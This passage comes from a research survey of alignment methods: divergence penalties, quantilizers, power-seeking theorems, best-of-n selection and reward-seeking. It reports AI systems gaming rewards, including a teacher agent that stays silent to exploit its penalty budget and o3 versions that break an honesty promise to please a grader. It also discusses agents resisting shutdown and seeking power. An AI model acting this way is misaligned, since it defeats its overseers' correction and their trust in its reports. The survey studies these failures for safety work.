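Another response is to change how the penalty measures departure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, follow up Kwa and colleagues' work by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, it is

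D(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ P(a) × (Q(a)/P(a))^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to the actions whose probability has increased most, and at infinite order only the largest increase counts. The agent with λ = 0.05 is 0.05 nats from the trader by KL divergence, 0.98 at order 2 and 4.87 at infinite order. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 2.3 nats away on all three measures, because it makes every plan it keeps exactly 10 times as likely.

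The best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence of order α usually discards every action that scores below some threshold t. It multiplies the probability of each remaining action by (U − t)^(1/(α − 1)) and rescales. At order 2, this factor is U − t. As α rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the factors become more equal, so the limiting policy is a quantilizer. The next table compares three agents with roughly the same average U.

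| Agent | Average U | Increase in the chance of a crash | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.05 | 3.70 | 130 times | −9.4 |
| Rényi limit of order 2, t = 0 | 3.77 | 43 times | −0.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 3.62 | 2 times | 3.2 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward, even for some heavy-tailed distributions. Their theorem doesn't cover power laws like the one in the earlier table, and it doesn't guarantee anything about V.

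To test the idea, they trained a small language model and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true value. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of the answers. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when a model learned to exploit a reward model with strings of tokens, which can produce high-scoring nonsense.

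The comparison may make the Rényi penalty look better than it is. The experiments gave every penalty the same weight, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi agents faced a stricter penalty. The first change to the scores would not affect a quantilizer, because it kept the ranking the same.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also prefer a penalty that grows faster with large increases in probability. They use the chi-squared divergence, Σ Q(a)²/P(a) − 1, and apply it to the states an agent visits as well as its actions. Penalising states matters because small changes to many actions can lead to states the trusted policy never visits. They define a proxy as a measure that correlates positively with true value under the trusted policy, with correlation r, and prove that their penalised objective gives a lower bound on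 the improvement in true value. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in language-model training, penalties on the states visited worked better than penalties on actions alone.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this by having the agent prepare for the worst true reward that fits the correlation. The improvement in V, measured in standard deviations, is at least

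r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²),

where z is the agent's improvement on the proxy in standard deviations and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. With r = 0.8 and z = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.38 if χ² is 1.5, but −0.4 if χ² is 5. The agent should therefore look for ways to raise the proxy that require little departure.

The difficulty is measuring r. In the trading example, the correlation between U and V is −0.41, so U doesn't qualify as a proxy and the guarantee doesn't apply. But an auditor would probably never see the crash plan, and without it the correlation is 0.99.

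### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

So far, P has been the trader's real behaviour. In practice, designers usually have a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that using such a model makes a KL penalty much less reliable.

The first problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never deletes the company's records, but the model trained to imitate them gives this a 1% chance. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person. Training can make the person's divergence from the model small without limiting the agent's divergence from the person.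 A quantilizer based on this model has the same weakness, since with q = 0.1 it could delete the records up to 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proof idea is as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the person behaves. A rival explanation agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the person will maximise U.
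2. The rival's program needs only a few additions: a description of the event, the definition of U, a search for a high-scoring policy, and one number used in the search. Suppose these take Δ extra bits.
3. The rival therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Because the two make identical predictions before the event, no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives maximising U a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent can follow that prediction at a total cost of roughly Δ bits of KL divergence.

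The agent incurs this penalty only once. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the penalty would be the same whether the agent maximised U for an hour or a century. An allowance of 0.01 nats per action would add up to that amount after about 70,000 actions.

More data on the person's behaviour helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

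They still prefer KL divergence to some alternatives. If designers instead limited how much probability the agent could move in total, it would move the full amount to the highest-scoring actions. With a 5% limit in the trading example, the agent would raise the chance of a crash by five percentage points. KL divergence at least rules out anything that is impossible under the base policy.

### The silent teacher

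Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. The agent's design guaranteed that its divergence from the base policy would not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

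With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of it. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with moderate success.

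A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model would do in only about one in 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, so the total budget seems to matter more than the average per token.

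The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple in general, because silence would be simple no matter how much reward it earned. Mixtral is also a rough approximation of the ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't directly confirm their theorem.

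### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Explanation 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Explanation 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
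| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, so the imitator asks a person what to do the remaining 20% of the time. If the true explanation is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person. The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, because a quantilizer that makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator does also makes it at most 1/q times as likely as the person does.

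This protection has several costs:

- Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might miss a plausible explanation.
- If the explanations disagree too much, every action may get a probability of zero, and the agent has to stop and wait for a person.
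- Requests for help become rarer, but they may never end. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, which still allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.
- Staying close to human behaviour limits what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues hope for performance that is decently superhuman, not the best possible.

Pessimistic imitation also doesn't fix the first weakness of KL penalties. It rules out anything the person would never do, as long as the true explanation stays in the set. But if the trader has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing the market, a budget of 0.05 nats still lets the agent crash it more than 1% of the time.

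### Making the proxy pessimistic

Designers can instead apply pessimism to the proxy and leave the agent free to optimise it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly look for answers that it overrates. At each step they draw several answers, keep the one with the highest score, and adjust the reward model to score such answers lower relative to answers from a reference policy. The reward model must still fit the human preference data, which stops it from lowering every score.

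They trained small language models to summarise posts, and a larger model judged how often the results beat summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty in training? | Win rate against people | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty ruined the model trained on ordinary rewards but slightly improved the one trained on pessimistic rewards. The second model moved far from its starting point and still wrote good summaries, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But this model did barely better than the one trained on ordinary rewards with the penalty. The experiment therefore shows only that pessimistic rewards can replace the penalty on this task.

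Xu and colleagues prove that their method performs nearly as well as any comparable policy that the preference data cover well, if one of the reward models they consider is exactly right. Neither condition is easy to check for a powerful agent. Their search for overrated answers used at most 128 candidates at a time, so it would probably miss an error that affects only one answer in a million. An agent trained without a penalty might still find that error.

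## Which of these agents would seek power?

A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this example from Russell to introduce instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.

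Omohundro argued for a version of the thesis in 2008, and Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Bostrom's list of shared intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers add keeping options open. An agent that pursues any of these goals has some reason to prevent others from interfering.

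Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the law would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, even if it were possible to get away with it. A maximiser would hold back only if its utility function gave enough weight to these things.

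### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises and proves part of the thesis for maximisers. The theorem covers an agent that acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states and always knows which state it is in.

A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can either let its operators shut it down or stay on and then choose between A, B and C. These four end states have utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are 4! = 24 orderings. Shutdown is best in 3! = 6 of them, and A, B or C is best in the other 18. A maximiser therefore stays on under three-quarters of the orderings.

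The proof starts with any ordering in which shutdown is best. Swapping shutdown's utility with that of A, B or C gives three new orderings, each of which makes staying on optimal, and no two swaps ever produce the same ordering. Staying on is therefore optimal under at least three times as many orderings as shutdown. Turner and colleagues originally proved only that the larger branch is optimal under at least as many orderings as the smaller one, and conjectured the stronger result.

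"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the utility an agent can reach on average across those goals. For example, an agent might choose between shutting down and entering a branch where it can reach any of three end states. If each end state's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. The branch has a power of 0.75, because the agent can pick the best of its three end states, and the highest of three such utilities averages 0.75.

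Sometimes, though, the option that gives an agent less power is best for most goals. Suppose a long route leads to A, B and C, and a shortcut leads only to A and B. The long route gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the shortcut is best for two-thirds of goals because it reaches A and B sooner.

The most widely applicable version of the theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leads to thousands of possible endings. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted maximisers would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would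 seek power.

### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to be a maximiser, by replacing optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some swap of its settings makes it favour the second set whenever it would have favoured the first. For a maximiser, the settings are the utilities of the outcomes. If n different swaps work and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. This result also proves the earlier conjecture.

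An agent that accepts shutdown whatever its utilities isn't retargetable. But in situations like the example, the result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. It even covers an agent that tries to minimise its utility, because shutdown is the worst end state in only 6 of the 24 orderings.

The next table compares three rules. The satisficer picks uniformly at random among the end states worth at least 5. The quantilizer's base distribution gives all four end states the same probability.

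| Agent | Orderings that favour staying on | Orderings that favour shutdown | Ties | Average chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 18 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| Satisficer | 12 | 0 | 12 | 75% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 75% |

The averages match because these rules distinguish between end states only by their place in the ordering. Over all 24 orderings, each rule gives every end state a 25% chance, and three of the four end states require staying on. Settling for a good enough outcome doesn't make an agent less likely to seek power when most of the good enough outcomes require power. The same is true of an agent that aims for an exact level of expected utility, unless it also applies separate safety criteria.

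Turner and Tadepalli suspect that training becomes more retargetable as it improves. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, isn't good enough to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items couldn't make it leave. A better algorithm might stay because the key in that room has a higher reward than a sword a few rooms away, and swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. By the same reasoning, they speculate that AI systems in 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complex behaviour, and that more capable systems might learn to.

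### Does a quantilizer escape the result?

The theorem about quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, which gives every available outcome, or lottery over outcomes, the same probability. A base distribution that imitates a person would be very different. In the example, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution stays on 75% of the time even at q = 1, where it does no selection. Likewise, a Pac-Man player who picked one of the game's possible endings at random would usually have to survive for a while to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, which takes far more skill than turning the steering wheel at random.

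Suppose instead that the base distribution comes from a trusted source that accepts shutdown 97% of the time and reaches each of A, B and C 1% of the time.

| q | Orderings that favour staying on | Average chance of staying on | Highest chance under any ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 24 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0 of 24 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 18 of 24 | 75% | 100% |

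The result doesn't apply to a quantilizer whose base distribution gives seizing power a low probability, provided q isn't too small. Because of the 1/q limit, no ordering can make the quantilizer favour staying on if q is more than twice the base distribution's probability of staying on. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer makes the same choices as the maximiser.

This way of avoiding power-seeking has the same weaknesses as the guarantee it relies on. A long series of separately quantilized steps can still add up to a seizure of power, and a base distribution drawn from the behaviour of ambitious companies would already include plenty of resource acquisition.

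### Does training follow the count?

The theorems count goals without establishing how likely training is to produce each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If training made each of the six orderings that put shutdown first ten times as likely as each of the others, the agent would accept shutdown with probability 60/78, or about 77%. Yet it would still stay on under three-quarters of the orderings.

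Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more possible criminal goals. But the larger number of possible criminal goals hardly makes the person more likely to have become a criminal. Thorstad expects something similar of a superintelligent agent that can learn values and has had reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

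The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 30 end states, one of them would be best under 30/33, or 91%, of orderings. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then designers could avoid the danger by offering it. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would value every dream about as much as shutdown.

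The second reply is more believable, but it undermines the original count, which treated A, B and C as independent outcomes. Defenders can still argue that people will give AI systems goals that depend on the outside world, where staying on matters. This seems reasonable, but it is an argument about which goals are likely and no longer relies on the symmetry between goals.

Turner came to agree with much of this criticism. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) mainly attacks the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme because schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that do well in training. In a footnote, Turner also describes the two power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

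The essay's main example, taken from other critics, is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so someone who simply counted functions would wrongly predict that the network can't learn to add. Turner also argues that rewards adjust a network during training and needn't become what the trained system pursues, so a count of reward functions may not be a count of the agent's goals.

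Turner still worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large tasks. The criticism of counting applies less in this case, because the goal comes from the instructions and nobody has to guess what training will produce. People can then judge from the task whether power would help.

### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to repair the argument by counting only goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. Suppose the agent does not face a choice about shutdown until after training. A goal would then fit the training rewards equally well if its reward for shutdown were swapped with its reward for some other state that was absent from training.

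The swap also favours staying on, because the agent can collect the other state's reward repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once. Suppose the agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

| Shutdown reward (once) | Other state's reward (each step) | Other state's total | Choice | Choice after swapping the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
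| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | Shut down | Stay on (50 against 0.2) |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | Stay on | Stay on (10 against 5) |

In these cases, the swap reverses a preference for shutdown but not a preference for staying on. This addresses the complaint that the theorems ignore training altogether. It only partly addresses Turner's addition example, where the misleading count was also restricted to functions that fit the training data.

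Experiments could help settle which goals training produces, but the evidence is thin. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model understood what people want, but a model's answer about a hypothetical plan is weak evidence of what it would do. By contrast, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that punishing such behaviour might teach a system to seek power discreetly, since power often leads to results that earn rewards.

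### From staying on to taking over

Even an agent that resists shutdown might not try to disempower anyone. Thorstad argues that the theorems are mostly about what an agent would do if people tried to stop it, and so don't show that it would have a dangerous goal. An agent that wanted to save whales, for example, would also have a reason to stay on.

The philosopher Gallow uses standard decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires, and finds biases that can conflict. An early action that leads to more choices is the first step in more of the agent's possible plans, which counts in its favour. But it also leaves more to chance, which counts against it, and Gallow has no general answer as to which bias is stronger. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

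Other philosophers question the link between rationality and these intermediate goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its present goals, which would remove one item from Bostrom's list. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds it examines supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

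*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. If one option brings more money and another more political influence, neither may count as giving more power overall, and then the thesis doesn't predict which the agent will choose. The paper argues that predictions become more reliable when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because such power would let it do almost anything the other options allow. If so, the thesis is least informative about the everyday choices on which developers can safely test a system.

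## What happens when learning systems are pushed towards a narrow target?

Developers can push a language model towards a narrow target without changing the model. They have it write many answers to the same question, score each one with a proxy for quality and use the highest-scoring answer. Several studies measure how this kind of selection affects true quality, in language models and in robots. Others examine whether training makes a model itself pursue the score, which is closer to the question of whether the model is a maximiser.

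### The limit on best-of-n

In best-of-n selection, an action can win only if it comes up in at least one of the n draws from the base distribution P. The chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so

Pr(best-of-n takes action a) ≤ n × P(a).

This is the quantilizer's inequality with n in place of 1/q. If the proxy never understates value, the expected amount by which it overstates value is therefore at most n times the expected amount under the base distribution, wherever the errors are.

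For the four trading plans, the hidden cost is below the limit at both n = 10 (1.65 against a limit of 2) and n = 100 (10.9 against a limit of 20). But a limit on harm doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the average true value V falls from 3.4 to −4.0 between those two points. V peaks at n = 8, and from n = 32 onwards the method does worse than imitating the trader.

A quantilizer with q = 1/n, like best-of-n, can multiply any action's probability by at most n, but it spreads probability differently. If there are very many actions and no ties, best-of-10 picks an action at the 91st percentile of the proxy ranking on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one at the 95th. The quantilizer also has a larger KL divergence from the base distribution, at 2.30 nats compared with 1.40. Reducing its divergence to 1.40 nats would require a q of about 0.25, which would lower its average to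 the 88th percentile. The quantilizer is therefore better if designers want to limit the increase in any one action's probability, and best-of-n is better if they want to limit KL divergence. Limiting the increase in each action's probability matters more when the worry is a rare disaster.

### Rising, then falling

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022), the standard reference for language models, shows that when an imperfect reward model picks the best of n answers, the true quality of the chosen answer first improves and then drops as n grows.

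Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to explain this mathematically. They convert proxy scores into ranks, so that only an answer's place in the ranking matters. Their main theorem is that, as selection gets stricter, average true quality either moves steadily in one direction or turns exactly once. This leaves four possibilities:

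- it keeps rising;
- it rises and then falls;
- it falls and then rises;
- it falls from the start.

The paper calls the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of methods, but the theorem also allows steady improvement.

Even the claim of a single turning point seems to need another condition. Suppose the answers in the bottom half of the proxy ranking are correct, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are wrong, those from there to the 99.9th are correct, and the top 0.1% are wrong. Best-of-n then gives a correct answer with probability

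0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.9^n.

This is 60% for n = 1, 39% for n = 3, 95% for n = 50 and 37% for n = 1,000, so quality falls, rises and then falls again. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it does for the trading plans. That condition is probably common, but where it fails, someone who stopped at the first dip could miss a large improvement.

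Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to decide when to stop. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. That setting can be n or, in a gentler rule called soft best-of-n, the parameter λ. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The chosen answer still has to be among the n draws, so the same limit applies. In their experiments, hedging reduced reward hacking and added little computation.

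They also propose a variant that draws one answer plus a random number of extra ones, with μ extra on average. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential rule that a KL penalty produces. It makes no answer more than μ + 1 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

Hedging can only correct for errors that appear in the scored sample. For the trading plans, the best n is 8. But a sample of 1,000 plans has a 90% chance of missing the crash, and without it V seems to climb towards 5 as n grows. An operator who relied on that sample might well set n to 1,000, where the real average is −81.

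### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Without true scores, a system can penalise answers unlike those the reward model usually receives. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this by training a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score before picking the best. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model, by contrast, had to be retrained to lower its suspicious scores.

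Yu and colleagues tested the method with a small Llama model on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| How the answer is picked | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
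| Reward model's score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, though every rule still ended below its peak. The most surprising result is in the last row, where picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best on two of the three sets. On those two, it appears that using the score did more harm than good and that most of the benefit came from staying close to what the model normally writes.

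This is the same idea that makes a quantilizer safe, and it has the same drawback. Caution lowers the scores of unusually good answers as well as unusually deceptive ones. It also does not protect against bad answers that look ordinary. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model, but acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

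In robotics, researchers can introduce the proxy's errors on purpose. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator called the verifier predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

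The experiment tested three faults in the verifier. One added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The robot, also simulated, attempted each of 60 tasks ten times under each condition. "Safe completion" means finishing the task without breaking any safety rule.

| Selection | Safe completion | Attempts with a safety violation |
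|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifier (average of three faults) | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selecting with a faulty verifier still helped slightly, but the faults removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible gain in safety. The paper's striking declines come from tasks that Khattar and colleagues picked because they show the effect. In one, the robot had to hand over a can of soda, and it completed the task safely in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates but only one of ten with 75.

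The evidence is clearer on how unsafe actions get past the verifier. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions and excluded every candidate the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The rule still picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates to choose from, and in 161 when it had 75. A larger pool contains more actions that are unsafe in ways the verifier can't detect, and no filter that relies on the same verifier can remove them.

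The limit on best-of-n gives almost no protection here because the robot chooses again every five time steps, up to 40 times per attempt. With 75 candidates per choice, selection could make a whole sequence of movements up to 75^40 (about 10^75) times as likely.

Soft best-of-n helped modestly. With the weak arm, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, and with the strong arm a different setting raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. With errors in position, the gain was only about one point. Khattar and colleagues tried four levels of softness on the same tasks, so the best results are probably slightly inflated by the optimiser's curse. Changing the weights on safety and progress rescued some tasks but worsened the weak arm's overall results.

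### Exploiting a score and aiming at it

In all of these experiments, the maximiser is a line of code that picks the option with the highest score. The results support the maximiser model's prediction that if a faulty U is pursued hard enough, the outcome is whatever U overrates. They don't show that the language model or the robot's controller is a maximiser, because selection leaves both unchanged.

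The same caution applies to many systems that learned to exploit a score in training, such as Carey's pinball player, which trapped the ball. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) from reward-seeking (working out what will score well and acting on it). A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A coding model might seek reward without reward hacking if it considers cheating on a test and behaves as intended only because it decides the grader would notice.

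Reward-seeking is closer to what the maximiser model describes. If a system pursues a high score, changing its beliefs about what scores well should change what it does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this prediction on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

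| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An agent that cared only about the grader would score 100% and 0%. One that followed the company's leadership would score 0% and 100%, because the documents always give leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version is much closer to the first agent. Before it read any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, which fits a model that had learned to expect rewards for finishing.

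A second experiment makes it less likely that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better or become more responsive to authority in general. Højmark and colleagues taught the models that different parties preferred different coding styles, such as double quotation marks, and measured the effect across 14 coding tests. The grader's influence relative to users and developers tended to grow during training. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two parties other than the grader, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

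Training that rewards cheating seems to make models respond more strongly to a grader's supposed preference. Switching that preference shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that had learned to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues used documents to convey the grader's preference because, when a prompt stated it, some models recognised the prompt as a test and chose the user's preference, expecting that to score well. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, the two o3 versions discussed the grader in about 31% of cases but acted to please it in about 40%.

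This is better evidence for the maximiser model than a fitted utility function, which didn't predict how hard models would work in Zhou and Ackerman's tests. This new evidence is still limited. The models chose between two fairly ordinary options, so the results don't show whether they would go to extremes for a higher score. The definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other goal, and such a model might behave very differently when nobody is grading it.

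The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project is weak evidence, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

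One hypothesis is that reward-seeking spreads when training is varied. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts in training, and each success reinforces whatever reasoning led to it. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times if the attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds, but only about 10 times if they are spread over 1,000. Asking what the grader wants can work on every kind of task, so variety doesn't reduce how often it can be reinforced.

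The model has to reason this way occasionally before training can reinforce it. In a toy model, the essay *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety makes such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is initially, the more variety is needed, roughly following a power law.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several models and training set-ups. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

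A model trained on varied tasks could do well either by seeking reward or by trying to do what the user wants. If the grader is always right, both strategies earn the same rewards, so variety alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Where the grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking scores higher because it aims at what the grader rewards. If this argument is right, developers should worry most about training that is both varied and badly graded.

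### Bounded targets and runaway behaviour

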